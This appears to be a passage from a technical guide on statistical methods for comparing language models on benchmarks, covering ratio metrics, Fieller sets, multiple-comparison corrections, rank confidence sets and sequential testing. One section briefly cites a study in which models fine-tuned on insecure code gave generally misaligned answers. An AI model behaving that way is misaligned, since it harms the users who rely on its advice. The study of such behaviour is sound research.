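For a single model, attempted accuracy and hallucination rate need no special formula. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists a fixed denominator as an assumption of the Wilson interval, including when analysts use it for *precision*, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct. The number of positive labels is random, as is the number of questions a model attempts, but this randomness does not matter when items are independent. Once we know which questions the model attempted, its successes on them are still independent draws with the same success rate. If an interval has the right coverage for every possible denominator, it also has the right coverage when the denominator is random.

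The delta method leads to the same conclusion. Let h be the hallucination rate and m the number of questions the model did not get right. An item contributes 1 − h if the answer is wrong, −h if it is partly right or a refusal, and 0 if it is right. The standard error is then √(h(1 − h)/m), the usual formula for a proportion of m items, so the relevant sample size is the denominator of the rate, not the size of the test. GPT-5 failed to answer about 3,660 of the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, so the standard error of its hallucination rate is about 0.65 percentage points, not the 0.51 that 6,000 questions would give.

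Anglin gives an example with *recall*, the share of true cases that a classifier finds. If 300 of 2,000 texts are true cases and the classifier finds 88% of them, the Wilson interval for recall is 83.8% to 91.2%. With only 30 true cases and the same recall, the interval would be 71.9% to 95.5%, however many other texts the test contained.

Anglin recommends a bootstrap for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it is not a simple proportion. The delta and Fieller methods also apply, because F1 is a ratio of two averages. It equals twice the number of correct positive labels, divided by the number of positive labels plus the number of true cases. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also uses the name F1 for the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which equals twice the number of right answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. That denominator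 is at least the number of questions, so it is never close to zero.

Comparing two models' hallucination rates takes more care because each rate covers a different set of questions. The analyst can still pair the data. For each question, they calculate each model's contribution as above, divide it by the share of questions that model did not get right, and subtract one result from the other. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by √n, is the standard error of the gap, and it includes the covariance. Even with a correct standard error, the two rates measure different things. The hallucination rates of P and Q would differ by more than five standard errors if they were independent, although the models give wrong answers equally often.

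### One baseline for many models

Developers often divide every model's score by the score of the same baseline, such as last year's model. Dividing by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the models on a single test. But it makes the errors in the ratios dependent, because if the baseline happens to do badly on the sampled items, every other model's improvement looks larger.

This effect is simple to calculate when all the models, including the baseline, are equally accurate and every pair of models has the same correlation c. If each model's item scores have variance σ², each ratio has variance 2σ²(1 − c)/(nμ_B²), and any two ratios have covariance σ²(1 − c)/(nμ_B²). Their correlation is one half for any c below 1, so even models tested on separate sets of items have correlated ratios if they share a baseline.

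If the baseline scores low by chance, many new models can appear to be improvements. Suppose nine new models are exactly as good as the baseline. Ignoring ties, all ten models are equally likely to come last, so there is a 1 in 10 chance that all nine new models beat the baseline. If the nine comparisons were independent, the chance would be 1 in 512.

The ratios of two of the new models to the baseline are not independent, because both are divided by the same score. Treating them as independent makes the standard error of the gap between them 41% too large in the equal case above. The baseline cancels when one ratio is divided by the other, so it is simpler to compare the two models directly.

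Averaging ratios over several tests is another matter, because a different baseline can then reverse the order. Suppose baseline X scores 0.5 on one test and 0.1 on another, while baseline Y scores 0.4 on both:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average ratio to X | Average ratio to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Model N | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 1.13 |

N is ahead relative to X, and M is ahead relative to Y, because a low baseline score gives a test more weight in the average. With the *geometric mean*, which for two tests is the square root of the product of the two ratios, N is ahead with either baseline. Chen and colleagues rank methods by the geometric mean of their closed fractions. The denominators therefore don't affect the order, but the baseline is also subtracted in each numerator, so the choice of baseline can still affect which method wins.

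### Denominators near zero

What makes a denominator safe is its distance from zero in standard errors, not its absolute size. Derumigny and colleagues call this the *signal-to-noise ratio*. If the denominator's true mean is μ and its observations have standard deviation σ, the ratio is √n × μ/σ. For a fixed nonzero mean, it always grows with n, so the usual theory predicts that the delta method will eventually work. To study cases in which "eventually" is too late, Derumigny and colleagues let the mean shrink as the number of observations grows. This can happen in practice, since researchers with more data often look at smaller groups or smaller effects. They find three regimes:

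| Signal-to-noise ratio as n grows | Behavior of the estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | The errors are approximately normal, and the delta method works |
| Approaches a nonzero constant | The errors are not normal, because the denominator still varies by an amount comparable to its mean |
| Approaches zero | The denominator is almost entirely noise, and the errors can follow a Cauchy-type distribution |

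Slutsky's theorem justifies the usual approximation only in the first regime. In the other two, the denominator stays random after scaling, so the analyst cannot replace it with a constant. When the numerator is also mostly noise, the ratio behaves like one normal variable divided by another, which gives a Cauchy-type limit.

The ratio can be slow to approach a normal distribution even when the denominator's mean is fixed. In one simulation, Derumigny and colleagues drew the numerator and denominator independently from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The numerator's mean was 1, and the denominator's mean was between 0.01 and 0.75. When the denominator's mean was 0.01, the delta method's coverage came close to 95% only with more than 300,000 observations. With 300,000 observations, the denominator's mean is about 5.5 standard errors from zero. This case is difficult because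 the true ratio is 100, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the denominator.

An accuracy is a much safer denominator because its standard deviation shrinks along with its mean. If a model succeeds on a small share of items, its accuracy is about √s standard errors from zero, where s is the number of successes. With a true accuracy of 0.01, a test of 3,000 items would give about 30 successes, which would put the denominator as many standard errors from zero as the 300,000 observations did in the simulation. B's accuracy, with 660 successes in 1,000 items, is 44 standard errors from zero.

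Relative error reduction has the same problem when the baseline is nearly perfect, because the denominator is then a small number of failures. If a baseline fails on five of 1,000 items and a new model fails on three, the new model makes 40% fewer errors, but their results may differ on only two items.

A gap between two accuracies can be small relative to its standard error. The gap is an average of 1s, 0s and −1s, and the 1s and −1s can nearly cancel while their standard deviation stays large. Suppose the strong model in a calculation of performance gap recovered beats the weak one by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.0126, so that the denominator is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is also 0.02, a new set of items of the same size has about a 6% chance of producing a negative gap. Dividing by a negative gap would reverse the order of all the methods, so a shared denominator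 is guaranteed to preserve their order only when it is certain to be positive.

No method can guarantee a given coverage with useful intervals if the true denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero, a result that Derumigny and colleagues credit to earlier work. They prove that if the analyst knows a minimum value for the denominator, guaranteed intervals exist, but only up to a certain confidence level. Their basic construction works below

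1 − 2/(signal-to-noise ratio)²,

if the analyst fills in the denominator's mean and variance. They suggest estimating this limit from the data and distrusting the delta method at any higher confidence level. A 95% interval then requires a denominator at least 6.3 standard errors from zero. With B's accuracy as the denominator, the limit is 99.9%. With the gap of 0.02, it is only 21%.

Derumigny and colleagues show that the percentile bootstrap, whose interval spans the middle 95% of the ratios from resampled data, is valid when the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit. Their proof does not cover the other two regimes. In their simulations, the bootstrap had better coverage than the delta method when denominators were small and there were a few thousand observations.

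### An unbounded confidence set

The Fieller method gives an unbounded set of ratios when the denominator is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Suppose an old training method improves a model by two points and a new method improves the same starting model by four. Each gain has a standard error of 1.26 points, and the errors in the two gains have a correlation of 0.5 because both are measured from the same baseline. The new method appears twice as effective. The delta method gives a 95% interval of −0.1 to 4.1 for this ratio, while the 95% Fieller set contains every ratio above 0.85 and every ratio below −5.6.

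The Fieller set is strange but correct. The new method's gain is 3.2 standard errors above zero, so the set excludes a ratio of zero. The old method's true gain could be slightly above or below zero, so the ratio could be a very large positive or negative number. The delta interval wrongly includes zero and excludes these large values. If the new method had gained only one point, neither gain would be distinguishable from zero, and the Fieller set would contain every number.

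A Fieller set is a bounded interval when the denominator is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and unbounded otherwise. Software that always prints the range between the two solutions of the quadratic equation would report −5.6 to 0.85 in this example, which are the values the set excludes.

### Whether to report the ratio

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies how training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in general, reports a ratio only if the denominator's confidence interval excludes zero. One of its comparisons shows why this rule is useful. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, while versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Dividing by the original model's observed rate of zero gives no usable ratio, but the difference in rates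 is 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

For a 95% interval based on the normal approximation, Nadaf's rule is the same as reporting a ratio only when its Fieller set is bounded. The rule is easy to apply and prevents the worst errors, but the denominators that pass tend to be overestimates. If the true gap is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.0126, the measured gap passes only when it is at least 0.025, which happens about 35% of the time. The gaps that pass average about 0.033, so the published ratios will usually be too small. The delta method can also still be unreliable for ratios that pass, because a denominator two standard errors from zero is far short of the 6.3 that Derumigny and colleagues' limit implies.

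Always reporting the Fieller set avoids this selection. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a physics paper, reports the set even when the denominator is indistinguishable from zero. One of its ratios has the form (A − B)/(A − C), much like performance gap recovered. Even if the three measurements are independent, the numerator and denominator share A, so their covariance is the variance of A. On a shared test set, their covariance also depends on the covariances among the three scores.

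A Fieller set may be too wide to be informative. In simulations for *Measured or Real?* (2026), which studies measurements that AI models produce, a Fieller-type interval for a corrected correlation covered the true value at least 95% of the time, against a target of 90%. But when the measurements were least reliable, the intervals averaged about 1.9 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. The method can be informative when the denominator is precise. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) uses it to estimate the level of diversity at which an effect changes sign, and obtains an interval of 0.626 to 0.720. The paper uses Fieller's method because the delta method understates the uncertainty unless the denominator is very precise.

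The plain difference is the best default for comparing two models on one test. It is always defined, its paired standard error is simple, and it shows which model is better as well as the ratio does. For the two training methods above, the new one leads by two points, with an interval of −0.5 to 4.5, so the data do not establish that it is better, let alone twice as good. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on a production model, they reported the result as a gain of 0.5 points, which was within noise, rather than as a share of a gap.

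A ratio is worth adding when the question is about proportions, such as what share of a gap a method closes. The analyst should then report the Fieller set, bounded or not, along with the numerator and denominator. It is even better to plan for a large denominator before collecting the data. Wen and colleagues, for example, chose their weak and strong models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

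## How can many models on one leaderboard be compared at once?

An analyst can compare many models at once by testing the paired difference for every pair and requiring stronger evidence for each claim than for a single comparison. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. With that many pairs, some will look different by chance even if all the models are equally good. The differences are also much noisier for some pairs than for others, and comparisons that share a model are dependent.

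### The covariance matrix

If K models answer the same n items, each item produces a list of K scores. By the multivariate central limit theorem, the scaled errors in the K averages are jointly normal in the limit. A *covariance matrix*, a table with K rows and K columns, describes that limit. The diagonal entry σⱼⱼ is the variance of model j's item scores, and the entry σⱼₖ is the covariance between models j and k. The variance of any gap follows from three entries by the paired formula:

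Var(gap between j and k) = (σⱼⱼ + σₖₖ − 2σⱼₖ) / n.

The matrix also shows how one comparison depends on another. If an analyst compares A and C with the same reference model B, then for item scores

Cov(A − B, C − B) = Var(B) − Cov(A, B) − Cov(B, C) + Cov(A, C).

Var(B) appears because both gaps contain B's noise. If all variances are equal and all covariances are equal, the correlation between the two gaps is one half, as it was for ratios to a shared baseline. Under the same conditions, A − B and B − C have a correlation of −½, because a chance increase in B's score lowers the first and raises the second. A − B and C − D are then uncorrelated.

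### Why one error bar per model is not enough

Leaderboards often print one error bar beside each score, but these error bars don't show how noisy the gap between two models' scores is. Wang gives the example of a baseline, A, and two models, B and B′, that resemble each other but not A. The gap between A and B is much noisier than the gap between B and B′.

Suppose models A, B and B′ each score about 70% on 1,000 items, with a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. Let the correlation be 0.9 between B and B′ and 0.5 between either of them and A. The standard error of the gap is then 1.45 points between A and B, but only 0.65 between B and B′. A two-point lead is therefore 1.4 standard errors between A and B, and 3.1 between B and B′. Measuring every model's noise relative to A, as CRUXEval did with a reference model, would not show the smaller standard error between B and B′, because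 each would get an error bar of 1.45 points.

Three models are too few to prove that no set of error bars can work. If readers square two models' bars, add the squares and take the square root, bars of 1.37 points for A and 0.46 points for each of the other two would give the right standard error for all three pairs.

This becomes impossible with a fourth model, A′, that resembles A as closely as B′ resembles B. The squared bars of A and A′ must have a small sum, and so must those of B and B′, so the total of all four must be small. But the squared bars of A and B must have a large sum, and so must those of A′ and B′, so the same total must also be large. Adding the bars without squaring them leads to the same contradiction.

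Wang instead plots the paired standard error of every pair of models against accuracy, which makes exceptions to the earlier rule of thumb easy to see. On SWE-bench Verified, two outliers came from SWE-Fixer, a software-repair system that had applied a fixed filter instead of generating new answers.

### The chance of at least one false claim

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false claim among all the comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimated this rate with 2,000 simulations of four equally accurate models on 400 shared items. Without a correction, at least one of the six paired tests was significant at the 5% level in 19.2% of the simulations.

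If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The rate is lower because each model appears in several tests, which makes the tests dependent. They would be just as dependent if each model answered its own set of items. Mandujano Reyes instead attributes the lower figure to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' expected scores. But in this setup, the part of the scores that all the models share cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the theoretical rate is about 20% at any common correlation below 1.

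The next table gives the theoretical rates for equally accurate models on a large test, assuming every gap has the same standard error. The last two columns show how many standard errors a gap must reach under two corrections, described below, that keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

| Models | Pairs | At least one false claim at 1.96 | Tukey cutoff | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
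| 4 | 6 | 20% | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 15 | 37% | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 3.16 | 3.26 |

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, model A led model B by 3.18 standard errors, which is strong evidence in a single comparison. If A and B were two of ten models, the lead would be slightly above Tukey's cutoff but slightly below Bonferroni's.

### One test for all the models

*Repeated-measures analysis of variance* (ANOVA) tests whether all K models could be equally accurate. It treats the score of model m on item i as a sum,

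s = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ,

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's advantage, δᵢ is how easy the item is for all the models, and γᵢₘ is what remains. The analyst first calculates how far the models' averages spread around the overall average, which gives the *model mean square*:

n × (sum of squared deviations of the K averages) / (K − 1).

The analyst then subtracts the model and item effects from every score, sums the squares of the remainders, and divides by (n − 1)(K − 1) to get the *residual mean square*. The test statistic F is the first mean square divided by the residual mean square. Subtracting the item effects serves the same purpose as pairing, and with two models F is the square of the paired t-statistic. For A and B, F is about 10.1, the square of 3.18.

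As with the paired z-score, the dependence between F's numerator and denominator is harmless on a large test. But the usual table of F values is right only if every paired difference has the same variance, a condition called *sphericity*. Families of similar models violate it. For A, A′, B and B′ in the example above, the residual mean square implies a standard error of 1.24 points for every gap. That is nearly twice the correct value for two models in the same family. For two models from different families it is 14% too small, so a nominal 5% test that uses it would give false positives about 9% of the time.

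The *Friedman test* ranks the models on each item and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. Mandujano Reyes recommends it as a check on ANOVA when each answer is scored as right or wrong. With such scores, however, the Friedman test with its usual adjustment for ties is the same as Cochran's Q test. An analyst can calculate its statistic from F, K and n alone, so agreement between the Friedman test and ANOVA is not independent confirmation.

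A significant F does not show which models differ, and it does not make uncorrected pairwise tests safe. Suppose six models are equally good and a seventh is much worse. F will almost certainly be significant because of the seventh, and uncorrected tests among the other six will produce at least one false claim about 37% of the time. Mandujano Reyes avoids this problem by recommending corrected tests after a significant F. The corrections below are just as valid without the F test.

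### Correcting the pairwise tests

*Tukey's test* uses the distribution that the largest gap between any two models would have if all the models were equally accurate. An analyst who claims a difference only when a gap exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution will make a false claim in at most 5% of repetitions. The test assumes normal errors and sphericity, and Mandujano Reyes notes that it is only approximate for clustered items or unbalanced data.

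The *Bonferroni correction* needs no such assumption. With m comparisons, the analyst calls a difference significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. Each true null hypothesis then produces a false claim with probability at most 0.05/m. The probability of at least one false claim cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 5%. In the four-model simulation, the correction reduced the rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

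*Holm's procedure* lets the analyst make at least as many claims as Bonferroni, with the same guarantee. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and rejects each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its cutoff. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before the first false claim, the analyst has rejected only false null hypotheses, of which there are m − m₀, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the cutoff is at most 0.05/m₀. A false claim therefore requires the p-value of at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to be no larger than 0.05/m₀, which has a probability of at most 5%.

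Neither argument depends on how the p-values are related, so Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence between models. Each p-value must still be correct on its own, which it won't be if the analyst ignores clusters of related items. Smaller cutoffs also require more data. With 15 comparisons, the first cutoff is 0.0033, and the exact McNemar test can't produce a p-value that small unless the two models disagree on at least ten items.

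Holm's procedure does not use the logical links between pairs of models. For example, if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. Khosravi and Huo (2026) use such links in *Rank Confidence Sequences* by testing whole orderings of the models, with ties allowed. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight. A simpler way to use the links is to count the pairs that could still be equal. With six models, one real difference leaves at most ten such pairs, not 14, so Holm's second cutoff can rise from 0.0036 to 0.0050.

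### The bootstrap of the largest statistic

Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, developed a less conservative correction that estimates the dependence from the data. For a leaderboard, it works as follows:

1. Divide each observed gap by its paired standard error.
2. Draw a new set of items with replacement, keeping all K scores on an item together. For each pair, subtract the original gap from the new one and divide by the standard error. Record the largest absolute value over all pairs.
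3. Repeat the second step thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff.
4. Claim a difference for every pair whose original statistic exceeds the cutoff. Remove those pairs and return to the second step, stopping when a round produces no new claims.

*Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) gives an equivalent description using intervals. In each round, the analyst builds intervals that jointly cover all the remaining differences, and declares a difference nonzero if its interval excludes zero.

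The distribution of the largest statistic depends on the joint distribution of all the statistics. The largest absolute value is a continuous function of the standardized gaps, so by the continuous mapping theorem, it converges in distribution to the largest absolute value in the gaps' joint limit.

When all the gaps are equally noisy, the first cutoff is close to Tukey's and only slightly below Bonferroni's. It falls further below Bonferroni's when many comparisons are nearly duplicates. Suppose a leaderboard lists each of five models twice, under different names. The Bonferroni cutoff, based on the 40 pairs with different answers, is 3.23. The bootstrap cutoff is about 2.73, which is the right value for five models.

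*Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that a related bootstrap controls the family-wise error rate in large samples, however strongly the quantities compared depend on each other. This holds even when there are far more comparisons than items.

| Method | What it assumes about dependence between models |
|---|---|
| Repeated-measures ANOVA | All paired differences have the same variance |
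| Friedman test | The models are interchangeable on every item if there is no difference between them |
| Tukey | All paired differences have the same variance |
| Bonferroni, Holm | Nothing |
| Romano–Wolf | Nothing, but the test must be large enough to estimate the dependence |

All of these methods, in their basic form, assume independent items.

Choosing which models to compare often matters more than choosing a correction. An analyst who decides in advance to compare nine new models only with one baseline has nine tests instead of 45, and the Bonferroni cutoff falls from 3.26 to 2.77.

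### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes applied these methods to six open models with about seven billion parameters. All six answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, sampled in proportion to the benchmark's 14 subjects, and their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 paired tests were significant at the 5% level without a correction, and three remained significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. The five p-values were below 0.001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.009 and 0.010. The fourth is above Holm's cutoff of 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so Holm's method rejects only the first three null hypotheses.

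Mandujano Reyes observes that pairing hardly mattered before the correction, since unpaired tests also found five significant pairs. It matters a good deal afterward, because the published standard errors imply that only one of the 15 unpaired tests would remain significant under Bonferroni or Holm, compared with three of the paired tests. Pairing also increased F in the overall test, from 2.90 to 4.45 when the analysis removed the item effects. The Friedman statistic was 22.2, exactly what an F of 4.45 implies.

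### A mixed model with a missing term

A *mixed model* is a more flexible version of ANOVA. It treats some effects as fixed, such as the abilities of the six AI models here, and others as random draws from a population, such as subjects and items. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a random effect for each subject but none for each item. The standard error of a difference between AI models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value of about 1.6.

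A subject effect raises or lowers all six models together, so it cancels in every comparison. The residual variance of 0.1834 still included item difficulty, which pairing should remove. Adding a random effect for each item within its subject moved 0.0572 out of the residual variance, leaving 0.1265. The standard error of a difference between two models is the square root of twice the residual variance divided by the number of items, so it fell to 1.30 points, close to the typical paired value of 1.28.

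With the repaired mixed model and a Bonferroni correction, only two of the three differences were significant. The third, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as an example of how a borderline claim can depend on the choice between two sound procedures. The mixed model and the paired test give different results because the mixed model uses the same standard error for every pair, whereas the paired standard errors ranged from 1.13 points, for two models in the Yi family, to 1.40. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, the paired standard error was 1.27, which gives a p-value of 0.0027. The paired test is preferable because it does not assume equal noise across pairs. With Holm's method, the third cutoff is 0.0038, so all three differences are significant even with the mixed model.

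The repaired mixed model still does not correct comparisons between AI models for clustering. Its subject effect is the same for every AI model, so it still cancels, and F is 4.45 with or without it. Mandujano Reyes describes Miller's clustered standard error for a difference as a special case of this mixed model, but the two agree only if the expected difference between AI models is the same in every subject. To let that difference vary, the mixed model needs another random effect for each combination of AI model and subject. The analyst would then have to estimate the variation from only 14 subjects and would need the wider cutoffs for small numbers of clusters.

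### Nine models from published totals

When only total scores are available, analysts can correct for the number of comparisons but cannot pair the scores question by question. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) tested all 36 pairs of nine models using accuracies that Meta's Llama 3 report gives for MMLU's 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

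All three gaps would be significant in separate unpaired tests, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas acknowledges that paired tests would probably be more powerful, so three is an upper limit. The limit is very loose, because a correlation of about 0.1 between the models' scores would probably be enough to make all three gaps significant after the correction, and Kotawala found correlations of at least 0.45 between neighboring models on MMLU-Pro. These results are therefore weak evidence that the neighbors are indistinguishable. Clustering by subject would make the gaps less significant, but the published totals do not show by how much.

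### From pairwise tests to ranks

A *rank confidence set* lists the positions that a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. An analyst can build one by counting. If two models are significantly better than model j, then j can rank no higher than third. If one of six models is significantly worse than j, then j can rank no lower than fifth. In general, the set runs from

1 + (number of models significantly better) to K − (number significantly worse).

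These are the sets for the six models on MMLU-Pro, based on the three paired differences that survive Bonferroni:

| Model | Accuracy | Models significantly better | Models significantly worse | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 0 | 2 | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 0 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 0 | 0 | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 0 | 0 | 1–6 |
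| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 1 | 0 | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 2 | 0 | 3–6 |

Any of the first four models could be the best. If no pairwise claim is false, each set contains its model's true rank, so the six sets are *simultaneous*, meaning that they are all correct together with a probability of at least about 95%.

A *marginal* set has the same guarantee for only one model and needs only that model's five comparisons. With Holm's procedure, the marginal set is 1–3 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and 4–6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Marginal sets suit a reader who chose the model before seeing the results, but a reader who asks about the winner after seeing the ranking needs simultaneous sets.

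*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents software that builds both simultaneous and marginal sets from a list of scores and their covariance matrix. The software simulates normal errors with that matrix and finds the cutoff from the largest standardized gap, across all pairs of models for simultaneous sets and across the pairs that include one given model for marginal sets. It can also produce a set that contains all of the true top three models, or any other number of top models, with a chosen probability. For a shared test set, the analyst must supply the full covariance matrix. ICRanks, another R package the paper mentions, assumes that the scores are independent.

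Khosravi and Huo tested simultaneous sets using six equally accurate models and 2,000 simulated items. With Holm's procedure, at least one set was wrong in 3.3% of runs using exact McNemar tests and 3.6% using paired z-tests, both below the nominal 5%. This result applies to a single planned analysis, not to repeated checks as scores arrive.

On a very large test, rank sets can separate models whose differences are too small to matter. In their work on MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an *indifference margin* in advance and testing whether the gap between models exceeds it. In the original comparison of models A and B, A's four-point lead is 3.18 standard errors above zero but only 1.59 above a two-point margin. A is significantly better than B, but the data do not establish that it is better by more than two points.

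### Why the bootstrap fails for tied models

One shortcut is to resample the items repeatedly, rank the models each time, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests this shortcut against rank sets built from paired t-tests and Holm's procedure, using simulations of 10 or 30 models with and without ties in the true scores. When several models tie, a rank set counts as correct only if it contains every position that the tied models share.

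| Average coverage | Bootstrapped ranks | Paired tests with Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 98% | 99.9% |
| With ties | 66% | 98% |

These averages combine sets with nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%.

The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed gaps as the true ones. If ten models are equally good, one of them must still come last in the original sample. Test sets resampled from that sample tend to reproduce the model's low score, so it rarely comes first in them, and its interval for rank excludes first place. With only two equally good models, the bootstrap has roughly the right coverage, because the interval excludes one of the two ranks only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

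More data does not solve this. With 30 models, uncorrelated scores and some ties, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals had about 57% coverage whether each model had 10 observations or 200. Real models are seldom exactly tied, but many are so close that the noise in their scores exceeds the true gaps, which causes the same problem. Holm's procedure avoids it by leaving two models unordered unless the difference between them is statistically significant.

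### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

A model's rank by average score on a leaderboard may not predict its rank on a new task well. In the same paper, Neuhof and Benjamini construct a *prediction interval*, a range of ranks that should contain the model's true rank on a task outside the leaderboard. They build a rank set for the model on every existing task, sort the lower and upper ends of these sets separately, and take one value from each list to form the interval.

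One demonstration of the method uses MMLU with 15 models and treats each subject as a task. Ten of the 57 subjects are set aside, and the other 47 each give a rank set for a model. The model's prediction interval runs from the 12th-smallest lower end of these sets to the 36th-smallest upper end. If a new subject comes from the same distribution as the 47, the lower end of its rank set is equally likely to take any of the 48 places in the combined order, ignoring ties. It therefore falls below the 12th-smallest with a probability of at most one quarter, and likewise the upper end falls above the 36th-smallest with a probability of at most one quarter. Allowing another 5% for errors in the new subject's own rank set brings the total to at most 55%, so the interval contains the model's true rank on that subject with a probability of at least 45%.

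This guarantee is much weaker than the usual 95%, and readers could easily miss that on a graph. Actual coverage is often higher than the guarantee. In simulations with 200 observations per task and the same choice of quartiles, the intervals contained between 69% and 83% of the true ranks on new tasks. To guarantee 90% coverage from 47 subjects, again allowing 5% for errors in the rank sets, an analyst would have to use the smallest lower end and the largest upper end, and the interval might then cover nearly every rank.

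A model's prediction interval can be wide because its rank on each task is uncertain or because its rank differs between tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed results for 44 models on 51 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. Two strong models, CAT and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals. CAT's rank was uncertain on most datasets, whereas RealMLP's was precise on some, especially those with numerical targets, and uncertain on others. More data for each task would narrow an interval like CAT's, but it would not remove real differences in a model's rank between tasks.

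Average ratings can hide such patterns. TabArena's Elo ratings, which summarize head-to-head results, placed one version of a simple nearest-neighbor method above five other models, but the prediction intervals put every version of that method at the bottom. On MMLU, the rank sets for high school macroeconomics separated the 15 models into several groups, while those for abstract algebra overlapped almost completely.

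The guarantee assumes that the existing tasks and the new one are drawn independently from the same population, and this assumption calls for the same caution with tasks as with items. To compare models on a specific kind of task, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend using only similar tasks, provided the analyst chooses them from knowledge of the field and not from the results. When they restricted TabArena to 18 tree-based models and 13 datasets with numerical targets, three model families consistently ranked at the top, with little difference between the tuned versions within each family.

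## What if the test set is consulted repeatedly or used to choose models?

Each extra check of the results gives an analyst another chance to make a false claim, and picking the model with the highest score favors models that were lucky on the sampled items. Neither a correct standard error nor pairing the scores fixes these problems. Some methods make repeated checks safe, but a model chosen for its score on one set of items needs to be scored again on different items.

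### Stopping when the result looks clear

Suppose A and B are equally accurate. A single paired test after 1,000 items gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the analyst instead tests after every 100 items and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises to about 19%. The z-score is approximately standard normal when the number of items is fixed in advance, by the central limit theorem and Slutsky's theorem, but not when the analyst stops because the z-score is large. With unlimited items and checks, the analyst would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

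Khosravi and Huo measured this effect for whole rankings. In their simulation of six equally accurate models, rank sets with a nominal 5% error rate were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs after a single planned check. When they recalculated the sets at 200 evenly spaced points, at least one set was wrong at some point in 30% of runs using exact McNemar tests and 51% using paired z-tests. When no models were tied but some differed by only 0.4 points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%, respectively.

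The simplest remedy is to fix the number of items in advance and test once. An analyst who wants a few scheduled checks can raise the cutoff. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses a cutoff of about 2.56 instead of 1.96 for ten evenly spaced checks of one pair. Khosravi and Huo's method allows any number of checks, at any time.

### A bet on every pair of models

For each ordered pair of models, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money. On every item, the gambler bets a fixed share λ of their current money that the first model will outscore the second. Their money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the first model is right, by 1 − λ if only the second is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the first model is not truly better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the expected amount never exceeds one unit. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then implies that the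 gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. This bound covers the whole sequence of bets, so the analyst can check the gambler's total after every item.

The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. In the original comparison, A wins 100 disagreements and B wins 60. A gambler who stakes 25% on A ends with 1.25¹⁰⁰ × 0.75⁶⁰, or about 157 units, and the five gamblers average about 41. Gamblers who bet on B average 0.07.

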